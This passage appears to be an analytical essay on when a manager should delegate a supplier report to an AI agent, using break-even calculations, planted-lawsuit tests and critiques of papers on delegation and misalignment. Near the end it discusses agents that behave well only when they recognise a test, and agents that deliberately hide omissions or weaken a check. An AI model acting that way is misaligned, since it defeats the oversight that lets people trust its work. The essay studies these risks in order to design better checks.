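The field evidence on multitasking shows little sign of a large or lasting effect. The Chinese factory workers became careful again after their bonus ended, and the Indian teachers' pupils improved in subjects that carried no bonus. The factory result may not apply to doctors, though, because they are more likely than clock packers to see their work as a vocation. The Zambian study doesn't settle the question either, because it shows who applies for a job, not how rewards affect people who already have it.

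The closest equivalent in AI is training on a narrow reward that weakens the model's existing good habits. The supplier's test with different weights on sourcing would also detect this weakening, whether or not "motivation" is the right word for what changed.

### Shaping an AI agent's aims

A principal who hires people has to find someone who already cares, whereas an AI supplier can try to train an agent to behave as if it cared. Wang and Huang represent success as a low $\lambda$, the weight the agent's behaviour gives to the reward rather than to the principal's aims.

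Developers can also train an agent to do by default what it first did only when instructed. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic has described a practice of recording each of the agent's failures in a file of standing instructions and periodically using these corrections in training. For the supplier report, a developer might first instruct the agent to search court records and later train it to do so without being told.

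This works only for failures that someone notices. If nobody discovers that a report omitted a lawsuit, no correction enters the file. Planted lawsuits let the supplier find such failures deliberately.

### How confident the manager has to be

Suppose that delegating the report gains the manufacturer 30 if the agent is trustworthy and loses it 170 on average if it isn't. The 30 might be staff time, and the 170 the cost of relying on a bad parts maker, less the time saved. "Trustworthy" here means that the agent handles the unverifiable part well, which requires both the ability and the tendency to do so. If $p$ is the manager's confidence in this, she should delegate when

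$$30p-170(1-p)>0$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 170/200, or 85 percent. In general, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$, where $G$ is the gain and $L$ the loss.

Now suppose a check stops half the bad outcomes and leaves the manufacturer no worse off in those cases than if the manager hadn't delegated. The expected loss from an untrustworthy agent falls from 170 to 85, and the threshold falls to 85/115, or about 74 percent.

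This calculation assumes that the check can detect the kind of harm that matters. If the whole loss comes from omitted lawsuits and the check only compares figures with their sources, the expected loss is still 170, and the manager still needs 85 percent confidence. The table also includes the case where half of the harm is detectable:

| Share of the harm the check can detect | Confidence needed if it stops half of that harm | Confidence needed if it stops all of that harm |
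|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 0% |
| Half | 81% | 74% |
| None | 85% | 85% |

The threshold in the bottom row stays the same if the check catches all of the harm it can detect instead of half. If the check also costs 5 per report, that threshold rises to 87.5 percent.

A check can move from the top row towards the bottom row over time. If the supplier trains the agent on the check's results, detectable errors become rarer, and most of the remaining harm is the kind the check can't detect. A record of few failures is then weak evidence that the agent is safe to rely on.

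When a check can't lower the threshold, the manager can try to raise her confidence with tests. Suppose she starts out 60 percent confident that the agent is trustworthy, and that trustworthy agents report 95 percent of planted lawsuits while untrustworthy ones report 70 percent. Each planted lawsuit the agent reports multiplies the odds that it is trustworthy by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After five in a row, her confidence is 87 percent, though one omission would divide the odds by six.

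An agent that recognises tests undermines this method. Suppose the 40 percent chance that the agent is untrustworthy includes 15 points for the possibility that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Even if she plants a thousand lawsuits and it reports them all, her confidence in the agent can't rise above 60/75, or 80 percent. To reach 85 percent, she needs tests the agent can't distinguish from real work, or another kind of evidence.

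The manufacturer can also reduce what she has at stake by starting with a small order. If a bad recommendation then loses only 30, and the gain from delegating is still 30, she needs just 50 percent confidence.

### Trusting an agent with any problem or with this one

The 85 percent figure applies to one decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the requirement changes when a principal delegates a wider range of decisions. In that analysis, the change depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning which options and problems it has access to.

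Trusting an agent with every possible problem is extremely demanding. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must trust its judgement completely, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she must come to expect that too. Herrmann and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Dorst and others.

They then prove a result for agents whose values may differ from the principal's. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. Whenever she then strictly preferred one option to another, the agent would have to strictly prefer it too.

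The proof turns any disagreement between the principal and the agent into a problem she shouldn't delegate. Suppose that, given what the agent believes and wants in certain circumstances, she would prefer option A and it would choose option B. We can then construct a problem with two options, one that gives A in those circumstances and one that gives B, which are identical in all others. Delegating that problem can only hurt her. The proof requires that such combined options always exist. A real agent that only writes supplier reports will never face most of them, so the theorem is mainly a warning against giving an agent unlimited authority.

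For a narrower set of problems, delegation can make sense despite disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an overly cautious forecaster who says there is a 60 percent chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40 percent chance when it is impossible. The principal has no information and thinks rain and no rain are equally likely. If a bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, the forecaster accepts it only when it will rain, which earns her an average of 25 cents. If the bet costs 90 cents, he always declines, although she would accept if she knew he had forecast 60 percent. But she would also have declined without him, so she loses nothing by letting him decide.

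Three examples with sealed boxes show how the factors trade off. In each, Alice can decide whether to open a box herself or leave the decision to Bob:

- **Better information, different values.** The box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so Alice would open it and gain 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values, but he values every result at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If he decides, she gains about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.
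- **A different attitude to risk.** The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice alone would leave it closed. Bob can again rule out a value, but he cares about the square root of each amount. His decisions gain her an average of 22.9 before she pays him.
- **Greater reach.** Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two better boxes. With each available box equally likely, she averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through him.

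In their second example, Herrmann and colleagues wrongly conclude that Alice should delegate to Bob for a fee of $50. The fee exceeds the gain. Even if she paid him only when he opened the box, she would lose about 2 on average, compared with nothing if she left it closed. Their scoring method favours Bob because it counts each missed gain twice, by leaving it out of the gains and by adding it to the losses, and Alice misses every gain when she decides alone. Delegating would be right with a fee of $10, so their broader point that an imperfectly aligned agent can be worth using still stands.

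The manager should therefore compare expected payoffs directly. An agent that can read court records in languages her staff don't know has greater reach, which may make up for some carelessness. Greater reach can also hurt her, for example if the agent can email the parts maker. Herrmann and colleagues observe that a principal could safely delegate even to an agent that wanted to harm her, provided the worst it could do would still leave her better off than the best she could do herself.

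They also suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error whether to delegate, but that this becomes less feasible as the stakes rise. The method also assumes that the principal sees how well each decision turned out, whereas the manager may never learn that the supplier report missed a lawsuit.

### Whether checking makes good aims more valuable

A supplier with a limited budget can spend it on measuring more of the agent's work or on improving its aims. Wang and Huang claim that these are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. They give an intuition for this but no proof. Their condition is

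$$\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial\kappa\,\partial\lambda}>0$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss compared with the ideal plan and $\kappa$ is the share of qualities that the evaluation leaves out. But this inequality describes substitutes. It means that leaving a quality out does more damage when $\lambda$ is high, so measuring it is worth more when the agent's aims are worse.

A small case of their model also points to substitutes. Suppose the report has two equally valuable qualities, sourcing and contrary evidence. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has two units of effort. The evaluation covers only sourcing and weights it correctly. If it also covered contrary evidence and weighted that correctly, the agent would spend one unit on each, for a total value of 2.

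| λ | Effort on sourcing | Effort on contrary evidence | Total value | Gain from also measuring contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The extra measurement has less to correct as the agent's aims improve, and better aims add nothing once the evaluation covers both qualities with the right weights. Similarly, in Besley and Ghatak's model, being able to pay a bonus was worth 6.25 with the unmotivated analyst and 0.25 with the most motivated one.

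Wang and Huang recommend planning training and evaluation together. This advice also applies when the two are substitutes, because a supplier that has already done well on one should spend less on the other.

The relationship can reverse when the principal may decide not to delegate at all. In the break-even example, suppose the manager's confidence is 70 percent. The check that stops half the bad outcomes gains her nothing by itself, because it lowers the threshold only to 74 percent. Raising her confidence to 80 percent doesn't help by itself either, because without the check she needs 85. With both, she delegates and gains 7 on average. The check is worth most, 12.75, when her confidence is exactly 85 percent. Above that level she would delegate anyway, and the check's value falls as bad outcomes become rarer, to 8.5 at 90 percent.

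Another reversal is possible if an agent with bad aims can weaken the check, as Wang and Huang conjecture very capable agents might. A check that catches half of a careless agent's omissions might catch none that another agent deliberately hides. Training an agent not to hide things, even if it remained careless, would then make the check worth having.
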